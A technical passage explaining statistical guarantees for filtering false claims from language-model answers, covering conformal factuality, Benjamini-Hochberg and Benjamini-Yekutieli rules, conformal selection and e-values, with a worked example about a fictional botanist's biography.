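For each calibration answer, the developer finds the lowest threshold such that the required fraction of retained claims is true at that threshold and every stricter one. The developer then ranks these thresholds to find the cut-off, as in conformal factuality. The condition must cover stricter thresholds because the final cut-off will usually be stricter than the one a particular answer needs. Covering them also makes failure monotone, so the guarantee requires only exchangeability and correct labels.

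For Marrowby, a requirement of 65 percent lets the filter keep all eight claims, because the true share never falls below 67 percent as the threshold drops from its strictest setting. With a requirement of 80 percent, the filter can keep only two. Six claims would be 83 percent true, but the filter would first have to keep three, which are only 67 percent true.

The same problem affects long answers. At a = 0.90, a false claim among the nine highest-scoring claims causes a failure as soon as the filter keeps it, because one error in nine or fewer claims is more than 10 percent. The threshold for such an answer is therefore the same as in conformal factuality, even if 40 true claims follow. Only answers whose first false claim comes tenth or later benefit from the 10 percent tolerance.

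Requiring 95 percent of claims to be true in 95 percent of answers limits the FDR to 9.75 percent, by Lehmann and Romano's inequality. For short answers, conformal factuality with a 10 percent failure rate gives a similar limit and will usually keep more claims.

Cherian and colleagues' rule, which allows up to three false claims per biography, satisfies monotonicity because removing claims can't increase the number of false ones. Three errors may be tolerable in a biography with 40 claims, but hardly in one with four.

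### Accepting or rejecting whole answers

Other methods accept or withhold each whole answer and limit the share of wrong answers among those they accept. Selective Generation, by Lee and colleagues, judges correctness by whether one text entails another, because two correct answers rarely use the same words. It supplements scarce human labels with automatic ones and chooses a threshold using bounds that hold with high probability over the calibration data.

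Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *LEC*, use a simpler rule. They sort the calibration answers from least to most uncertain and look for the highest uncertainty cut-off at which

number of wrong accepted answers ≤ α × (number of accepted answers) − 1.

At a target of 0.10, the rule accepts nothing until 10 calibration answers pass with no errors, or 20 with one error. In tests on four sets of questions, error rates stayed below the feasible targets, and the rule accepted more answers than methods based on confidence bounds, including 9 percent more on TriviaQA. Wang and colleagues also extend the rule to a pair of models, where the second answers questions when the first is too uncertain.

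They state the guarantee under exchangeability alone, but a small example contradicts it. Suppose the target is 0.50 and five answers, from least to most uncertain, are right, wrong, right, wrong and right. We pick one at random as the new answer and use the other four as the calibration set. At this target, the rule needs at least two more right answers than wrong ones. If the new answer is right, the calibration set has two of each and no cut-off passes. If the new answer is wrong, the calibration set has three right and one wrong, so the rule accepts everything. Every new answer it accepts is therefore wrong.

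With many calibration answers, the failure should be small because a single answer seldom moves the cut-off far. Angelopoulos bounds the instability of a similar rule by a term proportional to E[K]/(n + 1), where K here is the largest number of places the cut-off moves in the ranking when one case is left out. In an image classification test with 1,000 calibration cases, the estimated instability was 0.006, and accuracy among accepted predictions was just under the 90 percent target.

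When the unit is a claim, one could apply the same rule to the total number of false retained claims, but this would limit the pooled error rate, not the per-answer FDR. The rule would also need a larger correction, because a new answer with up to 25 claims could add as many as 25 errors. At a target of 0.10, that would put the total 22.5 errors over its allowance. To offset this, the calibration set would need at least 225 retained claims without an error, compared with ten whole answers.

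Claims from the same answer often share a mistake, so individual claims aren't exchangeable and can't be treated as separate calibration cases to keep the correction small. A calibration set with 100 answers and 2,500 claims has only 100 exchangeable cases.

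## Testing each claim with a p-value

Threshold calibration treats each answer as a single case. A developer can instead compare each new claim with past claims known to be false. Each claim then gets its own p-value, and a multiple-testing rule determines how many to keep. The cut-off adapts to each answer, but the method requires the false claims in a new answer to resemble those in the calibration set.

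### From past false claims to a p-value

Suppose the calibration set contains n₀ false claims. For a new claim with score s, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of false calibration claims scoring at least s) / (n₀ + 1).

The p-value p does not depend on the true calibration claims. If the new claim is false and exchangeable with the n₀ false calibration claims, the probability that p ≤ t is at most t for every t, by the usual ranking argument.

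The added 1 counts the new claim itself. *Semi-supervised multiple testing* (Mary and Roquain, 2021) explains that without it, a claim that outscores the whole calibration set would get a p-value of zero, which is too small to be valid. With 99 false calibration claims, a new false claim outscores all of them one time in 100, so the p-value in that case should be 0.01.

The developer has to fix the score and the decomposer beforehand, and the labels have to be correct. Exchangeability is the hardest condition to meet. If the calibration set contains only crude errors about celebrities, a subtle error about a botanist will score higher than most of them and get a p-value that is too small. The share of false claims can change between calibration and use, because the formula uses only the false claims in the calibration set.

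Long fabricated answers contribute many false claims to the calibration set and can dominate it. One remedy is to draw a single false claim at random from each calibration answer that has any. A false claim drawn the same way from a new answer is exchangeable with these, however strongly errors cluster within answers. But this exchangeability justifies only one p-value at a time, and a filter has to evaluate all the claims in an answer together.

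Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) emphasise in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the p-value is also valid only on average over calibration sets. With 99 independent false calibration claims, on average 5 percent of new false claims get a p-value of 0.05 or less, but this share has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points across calibration sets. With 999, the standard deviation is 0.7 points. Bates and colleagues also construct larger p-values that are valid for the developer's own calibration set with a chosen probability, but using them reduces power somewhat.

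The simplest filter keeps every claim with a p-value of at most α. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) does essentially this for citations in AI-written summaries of research. Its guard ranks a citation's score among those of known unsupported citations, and at α = 0.10 it flags an unsupported citation with at least 90 percent probability. This doesn't limit the share of the remaining citations that are unsupported, because that share also depends on how many supported citations the guard keeps.

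### The Benjamini-Hochberg rule

The 1995 paper by Benjamini and Hochberg that introduced the FDR also supplied the standard rule for controlling it. The developer sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

k-th smallest p-value ≤ α × k/m.

The filter keeps the k claims with the smallest p-values, or nothing if no k qualifies.

Suppose the calibration set for the Marrowby biography has 999 false claims and the target level is 0.10.

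| Claim | False calibration claims scoring at least as high | p-value | Limit (0.10 × k/8) | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Botanist | 3 | 0.004 | 0.0125 | yes |
| 2. Born in 1871 | 8 | 0.009 | 0.025 | yes |
| 3. Born in Trieste (**false**) | 14 | 0.015 | 0.0375 | yes |
| 4. Studied in Vienna | 29 | 0.03 | 0.05 | yes |
| 5. Collected mosses | 59 | 0.06 | 0.0625 | yes |
| 6. Field guide in 1909 | 199 | 0.2 | 0.075 | no |
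| 7. Medal (**false**) | 499 | 0.5 | 0.0875 | no |
| 8. Died in 1940 | 799 | 0.8 | 0.10 | no |

The rule keeps five claims. One of them is the false birthplace, so this answer has an FDP of 20 percent, twice the target. This does not violate the guarantee, which covers only the average FDP.

The filter can keep a claim whose p-value is above its own limit. If the claim about Vienna had a p-value of 0.055, it would be above its limit of 0.05, but the filter would keep it because the claim about mosses still passes. This rule is much more lenient than comparing every p-value with α/m, which limits the chance of keeping any false claim. Here α/m is 0.0125, so the stricter rule would keep only the claims about Marrowby's profession and year of birth.

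Suppose the filter keeps every claim with a p-value of at most t. Each false claim passes with probability at most t, so the expected number of false claims that pass is at most m × t. If k claims pass, a cautious estimate of the FDP is m × t/k, and the rule picks the largest cut-off t for which this estimate is at most α. For Marrowby, the estimate is 8 × 0.06/5, or 9.6 percent. The actual FDP is higher because a false claim happened to score very well.

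The estimate is cautious because it treats all m claims as if they were false. If only m₀ of them are, Mary and Roquain prove that

FDR ≤ α × m₀/m,

provided that the false claims, old and new, are all exchangeable with each other and independent of the true ones. For answers with two false claims in eight, the FDR is at most 2.5 percent. For a completely fabricated biography, it is at most 10 percent, so the filter must remove everything at least 90 percent of the time.

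Testing each claim with a p-value can protect against fabricated answers, provided that fabricated claims score like other false claims. A calibrated threshold doesn't give this protection, because accurate answers can keep the average error low even when fabricated ones are accepted. If a model repeats the same fabricated claim each time it answers, a score based on repetition will be too high and the p-values too small.

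The p-values for one answer are never fully independent, because they share a calibration set. If that set happens to contain few high-scoring false claims, all the p-values will be too small at once. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg rule still controls the average FDR under this kind of dependence, a result now in the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). (Claims that share a mistake are a separate problem, which may call for a stricter version of the rule or for another measure of evidence, the e-value.)

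Developers must also choose α before they see the results. At α = 0.05, the rule would keep only three of Marrowby's claims, and a developer who wanted to keep more might raise α to 0.10. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, point out that such adjustments invalidate FDR control. They calculate upper limits on the FDP that hold at every threshold simultaneously with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent, so developers can choose a threshold after seeing the results. The limits come from simulating how many false cases would pass each threshold by chance, and exchangeability completely determines the distribution of these counts.

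Song and colleagues tested their limits on problems such as drug screening, which have many more candidates than an answer has claims. The limits are likely to be coarse for short answers. If all eight claims in an answer were false and independent, at least one would pass a fixed threshold of 0.06 about 39 percent of the time. A 90 percent limit that allows for this possibility must be at least one false claim in five.

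### Using the true calibration claims as well

The rule limits the FDR to m₀/m times the target, where m₀/m is the fraction of claims that are false. When a quarter of the claims are false, a filter with a target of 10 percent has an FDR of at most 2.5 percent, so it removes more true claims than necessary. Conformal selection recovers most of this loss by also using the true calibration claims.

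*Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) developed conformal selection for shortlisting job applicants and possible drugs. In one of its datasets, only about 3 percent of compounds were active against an HIV target. Ordinary conformal prediction with 90 percent confidence had the intended error rate over all compounds, but about 80 percent of the compounds it labeled active were inactive. With a target FDR of 10 percent, conformal selection had an average FDR of 9.6 percent but found only 8 percent of the active compounds.

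For claims, with the version of the score that Jin and Candès recommend, the p-value becomes

p = (1 + number of false calibration claims scoring at least s) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of all calibration claims, true and false. (The published version breaks ties at random.) The numerator is the same as before, so each p-value shrinks by a factor of (n₀ + 1)/(n + 1).

These smaller numbers aren't p-values in the usual sense. A false claim can have more than a 5 percent chance of getting a value of 0.05 or less. The property that holds instead is

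P(the claim is false and p ≤ t) ≤ t.

This counts how often a new claim is both false and high-scoring, so it accounts for how rare false claims are. Jin and Candès prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg rule with these p-values controls the FDR when the calibration and test cases are independent draws from the same population, or satisfy a related exchangeability condition.

Suppose the 999 false claims in the Marrowby example came from a calibration set of 3,999 claims. Every p-value is then a quarter as large. The p-value for the field guide claim drops from 0.2 to 0.05, below its limit of 0.075, so the filter keeps six claims instead of five. The extra claim is true, so the FDP falls from 20 to 17 percent.

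Using the whole calibration set helps more when fewer calibration claims are false. If 5 percent of a model's claims are false, it shrinks p-values by a factor of about 20. In the HIV data, where nearly all compounds were inactive, it raised the share of active compounds found only slightly, from 7.4 to 7.9 percent.

In return, the new claims must have the same mix of true and false as the calibration claims. Dividing every p-value by four has the same effect as raising α from 0.10 to 0.40. If a user asks about someone the model has no information about and every claim is false, the filter may keep at least one up to 40 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for p-values based on false claims alone. Jin and Candès note that these older p-values have the stronger guarantee, since they control the FDR for any fixed set of true and false labels. They are probably the better choice for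 a developer whose users ask unpredictable questions, despite their lower power.

Both versions count every false claim equally, although a wrong dose can do more damage than a wrong birthplace. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, extend conformal selection to harms anywhere between 0 and 1. Applied to claims, their method would limit the expected value of

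(total harm of the retained claims) / (number of retained claims),

which is the FDR if every false claim has a harm of 1 and every true claim a harm of 0. If a developer rated the wrong birthplace at 0.2, the five retained claims about Marrowby would have an average harm of 0.04. The method uses e-values because p-values are poorly suited to controlling the average of a continuous quantity. Bai and Jin also offer a limit on the expected harm per case, counting withheld cases as zero. That suits an operator with a fixed budget for total harm, but it allows a filter to keep a few very risky claims.

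### How many false claims calibration requires

A conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n₀ + 1), which a claim gets by outscoring every false calibration claim. To keep k of m claims, the Benjamini-Hochberg rule needs p-values of at most αk/m, so the calibration set must satisfy

n₀ + 1 ≥ m/(αk).

If an answer has 20 claims and the target level is 0.10, the rule can keep exactly one claim only if its p-value is at most 0.005, so the calibration set must contain at least 199 false claims. With 198, the filter would remove a lone well-supported claim however high its score was. The required number of false claims drops quickly when more claims in the answer have high scores.

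| Claims kept out of 20 | Largest p-value allowed | False calibration claims needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 199 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 39 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 19 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 9 |

These minimums are enough only if every retained claim scores higher than all the false calibration claims. Mary and Roquain show that the same quantity, m/(αk), roughly determines how large a calibration sample must be to match the power of a test that uses the exact distribution of false scores.

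False claims are harder to collect when a model is more accurate. If 5 percent of claims are false, a developer has to label about 4,000 claims to find 199 false ones. The students who checked claims for *HalluHard* got through roughly 12 an hour, so this would take more than 300 hours at their pace. In conformal selection, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n counts all labelled claims, true or false, so 199 labelled claims are enough to allow a p-value of 1/200.

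More labels don't always make it easier for a single claim to pass. With 199 false calibration claims, it has to outscore all 199, and with 398 it has to outscore all 398, which is harder. With 399, one false claim may score higher, because 2/400 is exactly the 0.005 cutoff. The best sizes for answers with 20 claims are therefore 199, 399, 599 and so on, but answers vary in length, so no size is ideal for all of them.

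A coarse score limits how small a p-value can get, however many claims are labelled. Mohri and Hashimoto's score counts how many of five extra answers support a claim, so it has only six possible values. Suppose 3 percent of false claims are supported by all five. Even a claim with the top score then gets a p-value of about 0.03, and in an answer with 20 claims the filter needs at least six claims with that score before it can keep any. Breaking ties at random would let some of them through, but the filter might then keep one claim and drop another with the same score, so a finer score is a better solution.

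### One answer at a time or many together

The resolution limit is a good reason to test claims from many answers at once. Suppose a service pools 100 answers with 20 claims each and the rule keeps 1,200 of the 2,000 claims. The largest p-value allowed is then 0.10 × 1,200/2,000, or 0.06, which requires at least 16 false calibration claims. If an answer has only one good claim, that claim no longer needs a p-value as low as 0.005 to be kept.

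With pooling, however, the FDP is the false share of all retained claims in the batch, so the rule controls its average over batches, not over answers. For large batches, this average is close to the pooled error rate. A user could receive an entirely false answer even when the batch meets its target.

Whether a claim passes also depends on what other people asked. Suppose the service tests the Marrowby biography together with a fabricated one, whose eight false claims all have p-values above 0.10. The limits are now 0.10 × k/16, and only three claims pass, all about Marrowby. The filter now removes the claims about her studies and her mosses because someone else's question produced a fabricated biography. One of the three remaining claims is the false birthplace, so the FDP rises to 33 percent. Testing her biography together with very accurate ones would make the limits more lenient.

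A chatbot can't wait for a batch of answers, so it will usually have to test each one separately. Pooling claims across answers is better suited to jobs such as checking an archive of generated reports overnight, where the operator cares about the total number of errors. Neither approach solves the problem of clustered errors, because claims in the same answer may share a mistake, and adding claims from other answers doesn't make those claims independent.

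### CiteGuard

*CiteGuard*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies this approach to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. The null hypothesis is that the evidence does not support the claim. CiteGuard converts a score for each claim-evidence pair into a p-value, then uses the Benjamini-Hochberg rule, or the version corrected for dependence, to decide which claims to keep with their citations.

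The experiments used Natural Questions and FEVER, a collection of short statements to check against Wikipedia. Without the filter, 28 to 31 percent of accepted claims were unsupported. With a target of 10 percent, the filter brought that rate below 10 percent and kept 86 to 92 percent of the supported claims. This retention is far better than in most of the conformal factuality results, but CiteGuard's target is much less strict because it allows some unsupported claims in an answer.

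The abstract gives the final rate as "below 10%", while the summary for general readers gives it as "about 10%". The difference matters because it bears on how the p-values are computed. If 300 of 1,000 claims are unsupported and the filter keeps 630 of the 700 supported ones, a 10 percent rate means that about 70 unsupported claims got through. With valid p-values based on unsupported claims alone, the cut-off would be about 0.065 and only about 20 would get through, for a rate of 3 percent. A rate near 10 percent would instead fit p-values that use the whole calibration set, as in conformal selection, or p-values that are simply too small. If they use the whole calibration set, the guarantee would depend on the share of unsupported claims staying the same.

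These results are encouraging for claims that a system can check against a document. They are weaker evidence for long answers, because FEVER's separate statements don't share mistakes the way claims in an invented biography do. CiteGuard also works sentence by sentence, and a sentence with one unsupported detail can contain several supported ones.

Choi, Guo and colleagues presented an unrelated system, also called *CiteGuard*, at another 2026 conference. Their agent judges whether a model's citations match those a human author would choose for the same text, rather than limiting the share of unsupported claims. In the more closely related *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Yan and colleagues treat each detail a model generates about an image as a hypothesis and filter out the unreliable ones.

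### Tests of a whole answer

Other methods use the same vocabulary but test something larger than a claim. *FactTest* (Nie, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can answer a given question correctly, and the system declines to answer if the evidence is too weak. The paper limits the probability of accepting an answer given that it is wrong, and reports accuracy improvements of more than 40 percent on question-answering benchmarks. This limit does not cap the share of accepted answers that are wrong, because that share also depends on how often the model is wrong.

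In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2026) reverse the null hypothesis and assume that the model is not hallucinating. They calculate several uncertainty scores for each question, such as how much the meaning varies across 20 sampled answers. They convert each score to a conformal p-value by comparing it with scores from questions that the model usually answers correctly. They then apply a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg rule that allows for dependence between the p-values, and flag a hallucination if any p-value falls below its limit.

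The multiple tests are therefore several scores for one question, not several claims in one answer. Combining scores is useful because Li and colleagues found that individual scores vary a lot in quality between models and datasets. But the method controls only the false alarm rate, the share of correctly answered questions that it flags, so a detector that flagged nothing would meet the target and miss every hallucination.

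## Claims that are wrong together

A model that confuses Tilda Marrowby with another botanist may get the birthplace, the studies and the field guide wrong at once. Those false claims may also score well together, because the model makes the same mix-up every time it answers. Statistical dependence between claims has three sources:

- Claims in a new answer can share a cause, such as a mistaken identity or a bad document.
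- The p-values for a new answer all come from one calibration set, so an unlucky set makes all of them too small at once.
- Calibration claims come in clusters, one for each answer, so they hold less information than their number suggests.

Sharing a calibration set does little harm to the Benjamini-Hochberg rule, but a shared cause of errors can break its guarantee. Clustering also makes calibration less reliable.

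### When a whole answer is true or false

If each of a service's answers is either wholly true or wholly false, as in the earlier example of service C, an FDR of 10 percent allows one answer in ten to be wholly false. When claims are dependent, the same FDR can let through many more false claims. Suppose a model fabricates all eight claims in a biography, and the filter applies the Benjamini-Hochberg rule at a target level of 0.10. If the eight p-values are independent and uniform, the rule keeps at least one claim 10 percent of the time, and in 83 percent of those cases it keeps exactly one. If all eight claims have the same uniform p-value, the rule still keeps claims 10 percent of the time, but it then keeps all eight. The FDR is 10 percent in both cases, but the average number of false claims kept per fabricated biography rises from 0.12 to 0.8.

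### Positive dependence and the shared calibration set

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent p-values. In 2001 Benjamini and Yekutieli extended it to p-values with positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). The subset here is the false claims. PRDS requires that learning that one false claim has a larger p-value never makes it less likely that the other p-values are large too.

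The formal definition, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives it, uses nondecreasing sets. A set A of possible p-values is nondecreasing if raising any of the p-values never takes them out of A. "All p-values are above 0.05" describes such a set. PRDS requires that for every false claim i and every nondecreasing set A,

P((p₁, …, pₘ) is in A | pᵢ = x) never decreases as x increases.

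A shared calibration set creates only weak dependence of this kind. Bates and colleagues calculated that the correlation between the p-values of two new false claims is 1/(n₀ + 2), where n₀ is the number of false calibration claims. With 999 false calibration claims, the correlation is about 0.001. They proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg rule still controls the false discovery rate with a shared calibration set by showing that these p-values satisfy PRDS.

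Some methods fail even with this small correlation. Fisher's combination test combines many p-values to test whether every null hypothesis in a batch is true. Bates and colleagues showed that when there are three times as many new cases as calibration cases, a Fisher test designed for a 5 percent false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5 percent in large samples.

The PRDS theorem also assumes that the new cases for which the null hypothesis is true are independent of each other and of the calibration data. This is a reasonable assumption for unrelated card transactions, but claims can easily violate it, since the false claims in one biography may all stem from one mistake. If the mistake pushes all their scores in the same direction, the p-values may still satisfy PRDS, but exchangeability doesn't imply this, so it is an extra assumption about the model.

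Dependence can also be negative. Suppose an answer gives two false birthplaces for Marrowby, Trieste and Ljubljana, and we score each by how often it recurs when the model answers again. A new answer that names Trieste probably doesn't name Ljubljana, so a high score for one tends to go with a low score for the other, which violates PRDS.

Lee and Ren (2025), in *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values*, study data that come in groups, just as claims are grouped into answers. They compute a valid p-value for each new case by comparing it with one randomly drawn case from each calibration group, but they construct an example in which the Benjamini-Hochberg rule substantially exceeds its target FDR with these p-values. The rule had no such problem in their ordinary simulations, so it seems to fail only under an unfavourable pattern of dependence. A developer can't tell from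 the p-values of one answer whether that pattern is present.

### What clustered calibration claims are worth

Clustering reduces the value of a calibration set even when every label is correct. Let N be the number of calibration claims, b the number per answer and ρ the correlation between two claims from the same answer. The correlation is between whatever the developer wants to average, for instance whether each claim is false. Each claim is correlated with b − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (b − 1)ρ. The claims are therefore worth about as much as

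N / (1 + (b − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 2,000 claims from 100 answers and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, and the 2,000 claims carry about as much information as 300 independent ones. If 20 percent of them are false, a developer who ignores the clusters would put the standard error of that figure at 0.9 percentage points. It is really 2.3.

Labelling more claims from the same answers barely helps. Labelling 40 claims from each of the 100 answers would double the work but raise the effective number only from about 300 to 315. Labelling 20 claims from each of 200 answers would take the same work and raise it to about 600. Lee and Ren likewise note that the power of one of their methods depends mostly on the number of groups, while the number of cases per group mainly affects its stability.

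Calibrating on whole answers, as conformal factuality and conformal risk control do, avoids the problem. Only the answers have to be exchangeable, no matter how strongly the claims within them depend on each other. But the developer no longer gets separate evidence for each claim or a cut-off that adapts to the p-values in each answer.

### The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction

A developer who wants to keep the p-values can pay for protection against any dependence. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that it is enough to run the Benjamini-Hochberg rule at a stricter level, α/ℓ, where

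ℓ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

and m is the number of claims. For the eight claims about Marrowby, ℓ is 2.72, so a target of 0.10 becomes 0.037. The limits for the three smallest p-values are now 0.0046, 0.0092 and 0.0138. The p-values are 0.004, 0.009 and 0.015, and the larger ones miss their limits too. The corrected rule therefore keeps two claims instead of five, Marrowby's profession and year of birth. Both are true, but the filter has lost two more true claims in order to remove one false one.

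The divisor grows slowly, to 3.6 for 20 claims and 4.5 for 50. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, note that nobody can improve this factor in general. They also state what the uncorrected rule guarantees under any dependence, provided each p-value is valid:

FDR ≤ α × ℓ × m₀/m,

where m₀ is the number of false claims. With two false claims in eight, this is 6.8 percent, so the uncorrected rule already meets a 10 percent target. If all eight are false, it is 27 percent. The correction is thus mainly insurance against answers that are mostly false, which are also the answers where a shared mistake is most likely. Conformal selection has no such slack to fall back on, because its smaller p-values already take advantage of the share of claims that are true.

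Weaker assumptions than PRDS give intermediate guarantees. In *Private False Discovery Rate Control*, Dwork, Su and Zhang (2015) assume only that the true null hypotheses, which here are the false claims, are independent of each other. The false claims may depend on the true ones in any way. The FDR is then at most α × ln(1/α) + Cα, with C below 3, so at a target α of 0.10 it could be as high as 53 percent. This bound doesn't grow with the number of claims, so it suits a study of a million genetic variants. For an answer with fewer than about 110 claims, the bound that assumes nothing about dependence is tighter.

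### E-values and the e-BH rule

An e-value measures evidence in a way that makes dependence much easier to handle. It is a number e that is never negative and satisfies

E[e] ≤ 1 if the claim is false.

An e-value is like the payout from a one-dollar bet that the claim is true. If the claim is false, the bet makes no money on average, so by Markov's inequality it has at most a 5 percent chance of paying 20 dollars or more. A payout of 20 dollars is therefore good evidence that the claim is true. By the same inequality, the reciprocal of an e-value, 1/e, is always a valid p-value.

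The e-BH rule, which Wang and Ramdas introduced, sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which

k-th largest e-value ≥ m/(αk).

The e-BH procedure keeps the k claims with the largest e-values. It applies the Benjamini-Hochberg rule to 1/e, but controls the FDR under any dependence between the e-values without a correction.

The proof takes three steps. Suppose the rule keeps R claims. Every retained claim has an e-value of at least m/(αR), so 1/R is at most αe/m for that claim. The FDP is the sum of 1/R over the false retained claims, and e-values are never negative, so adding the false claims that the filter removed can only increase the bound:

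FDP ≤ (α/m) × (sum of the e-values of all false claims).

Finally, take the average of both sides. Each of the m₀ false claims has an expected e-value of at most 1, so

FDR ≤ α × m₀/m.

The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values no matter how the terms depend on each other, so the argument still holds when claims are wrong together.

*A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) restates this proof under an even weaker condition. A false claim's e-value may average more than 1, as long as the expected e-values of all the false claims add up to no more than m. Small errors also have a limited effect. If the e-values of false claims average up to 1.2 instead of 1, then by Wang and Ramdas's argument a 10 percent target becomes 12 percent at worst. They know of no comparably simple result for p-values.

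The rule doesn't require any assumption about how new claims depend on each other, but each e-value still has to be valid. A developer who treats clustered calibration claims as exchangeable with a new claim can end up with invalid e-values.

### The price in power

Converting existing p-values into e-values is the simplest option but usually a poor one. One valid conversion, e = 1/√p − 1, turns the p-value of 0.004 for Marrowby's best claim into an e-value of 14.8. The rule requires an e-value of at least 80 to keep that claim alone, and at least 10 from every claim to keep all eight. The filter removes the entire biography, whereas the Benjamini-Hochberg rule kept five claims and the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction kept two.

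Building e-values directly from the calibration scores works better. Fix a score threshold t in advance, and give each new claim that scores at least t the value

e = (n₀ + 1) / (1 + number of false calibration claims scoring at least t).

Claims below the threshold get an e-value of zero. If a new claim is false and exchangeable with the n₀ false calibration claims, its expected e-value is at most 1, because e-values calculated the same way for all n₀ + 1 claims add up to at most n₀ + 1. For Marrowby, with 999 false calibration claims and a target of 0.10, the result depends heavily on the threshold.

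| Threshold | False calibration claims at or above it | E-value of each passing claim | E-value required | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 14 | 66.7 | 26.7 | 3 |
| 0.84 | 29 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 59 | 16.7 | 16.0 | 5 |
| 0.55 | 199 | 5.0 | 13.3 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.75, e-BH keeps the same five claims as the Benjamini-Hochberg rule. At 0.55, six claims pass the threshold, but none has a large enough e-value, so e-BH keeps none of them. Picking 0.75 after looking at Marrowby's scores would not be allowed, because the e-values are valid only for a threshold that doesn't depend on the claim under test.

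Lee and Ren set the threshold mostly from the data. For each new group, they use the calibration groups and the other new groups. They aim slightly below the target, at 0.9 times α, to avoid falling just short and keeping nothing. In simulations with 200 calibration groups, their method met its FDR targets and had almost the same power as the Benjamini-Hochberg rule with the corresponding p-values. It also met its targets on California census data, where the task was to pick out groups of people earning more than $50,000, with 650 groups for calibration and 200 for testing.

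Applied to claims, the method would treat each answer as a group, and two of its conditions may not hold. Claims within an answer must be exchangeable, but the first claim in a biography is usually more likely to be correct than the fifth. Shuffling the claims at random fixes this. The number of claims in an answer must also be unrelated to their content, which fails if longer answers contain more errors, and shuffling doesn't fix that. The method's way of setting the threshold also works best with a batch of answers, because it can then use information from the other answers.

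Even with good e-values, e-BH often removes more true claims than necessary. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that its FDR is often far below the target. Wang and Ramdas show how to multiply the e-values by a factor greater than 1 when the distribution of e-values for false claims is known. In stylised examples, the factor is commonly between 1.3 and 10. For claims in model answers, a developer would have to estimate that distribution.

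### Choosing the level after seeing the scores

E-values also help when a user wants to change the target level after seeing the results. Suppose a user sets the level to 0.10, gets two claims, and then notices that 0.01 would have given the same two. Reporting 0.01 would sound much more reassuring, but a p-value guarantee covers only a level chosen in advance.

Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues (2026), in *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs*, let the user choose afterwards. They start with a function f that is high when an output looks correct. From each calibration answer i they take fᵢ*, the highest value of f among its incorrect outputs, or zero if there are none. The e-value of a new output is

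e = (n + 1) × f / (f + f₁* + … + fₙ*),

and its e-score is 1/e, so a low e-score is good. The user keeps every output with an e-score of at most α. Each calibration answer contributes only one number, so the calculation requires exchangeable answers but no assumption about errors within them.

The choice of f strongly affects power. If f is a probability and the highest value from each of 99 calibration answers add up to 30 in total, an output with f = 1 has an e-value of only 100/31, or 3.2. Its e-score is 0.31, so no output can pass at 0.10. Dhillon and colleagues therefore also use the odds, which turn a probability of 0.99 into 99, and a similar transformation. They average the three resulting e-values, which is valid however the e-values depend on one another.

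The guarantee concerns the chance of keeping anything incorrect, as in conformal factuality, and not the FDR:

E[(1 if the filter keeps an incorrect output, otherwise 0) / α] ≤ 1.

For a fixed α, this means that the filter fails with probability at most α. When α varies, the failure rate at a particular α can be higher than that α. If a user chooses 0.05 half the time and 0.20 the other half, the filter could fail 10 percent of the time at 0.05, twice the stated rate, as long as it never fails at 0.20. The average ratio of failure rate to α would still be 1.

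One test used ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which human experts had marked the first wrong step. Each output was a solution up to a given step, and it counted as incorrect if it included the marked step. The other tests used whole answers rated for qualities such as honesty and truthfulness. Dhillon and colleagues calculated the average ratio for the worst possible choice of α on every question. It was between 7.2 and 9.6 with p-values, and between 0.91 and 1.01 with the combined e-scores. A real user could not make the worst choice every time, because that requires knowing which outputs are wrong. But under more realistic strategies, users of p-values still failed more often than their chosen levels implied, while users of e-scores did not. E-scores kept fewer correct outputs when the level could not exceed 1.

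Zhu and Simeone (2026), in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, provide the corresponding method for the FDR. Their e-value divides a new case's score by the average score over the calibration cases and the new case itself, so it doesn't depend on any target level. For every k, they report an estimated FDP for the k cases with the largest e-values:

estimate = m / (k × k-th largest e-value).

The user can compare all these sets and pick one. Suppose the e-values of Marrowby's claims are 30, 24, 20, 15, 9, 2, 0.5 and 0.1. At a fixed target of 0.10, e-BH would keep nothing. With the choice left open, the user could take four claims with an estimate of 13 percent or five with an estimate of 18 percent. The false birthplace is among them, so the real FDP would be 25 or 20 percent. The guarantee is again an average,

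E[FDP / estimate] ≤ 1,

and it follows from the e-BH proof, because the same upper bound on the ratio applies whichever set the user picks. It implies only approximately that the average estimate is at least as large as the FDR. Zhu and Simeone also cap the estimate at 1, and the argument doesn't cover sets that reach the cap. If a single claim is always false and the user always keeps it, the average ratio with the cap is above 1 unless the e-value never varies. A developer should therefore rule out sets with an estimate of 1.

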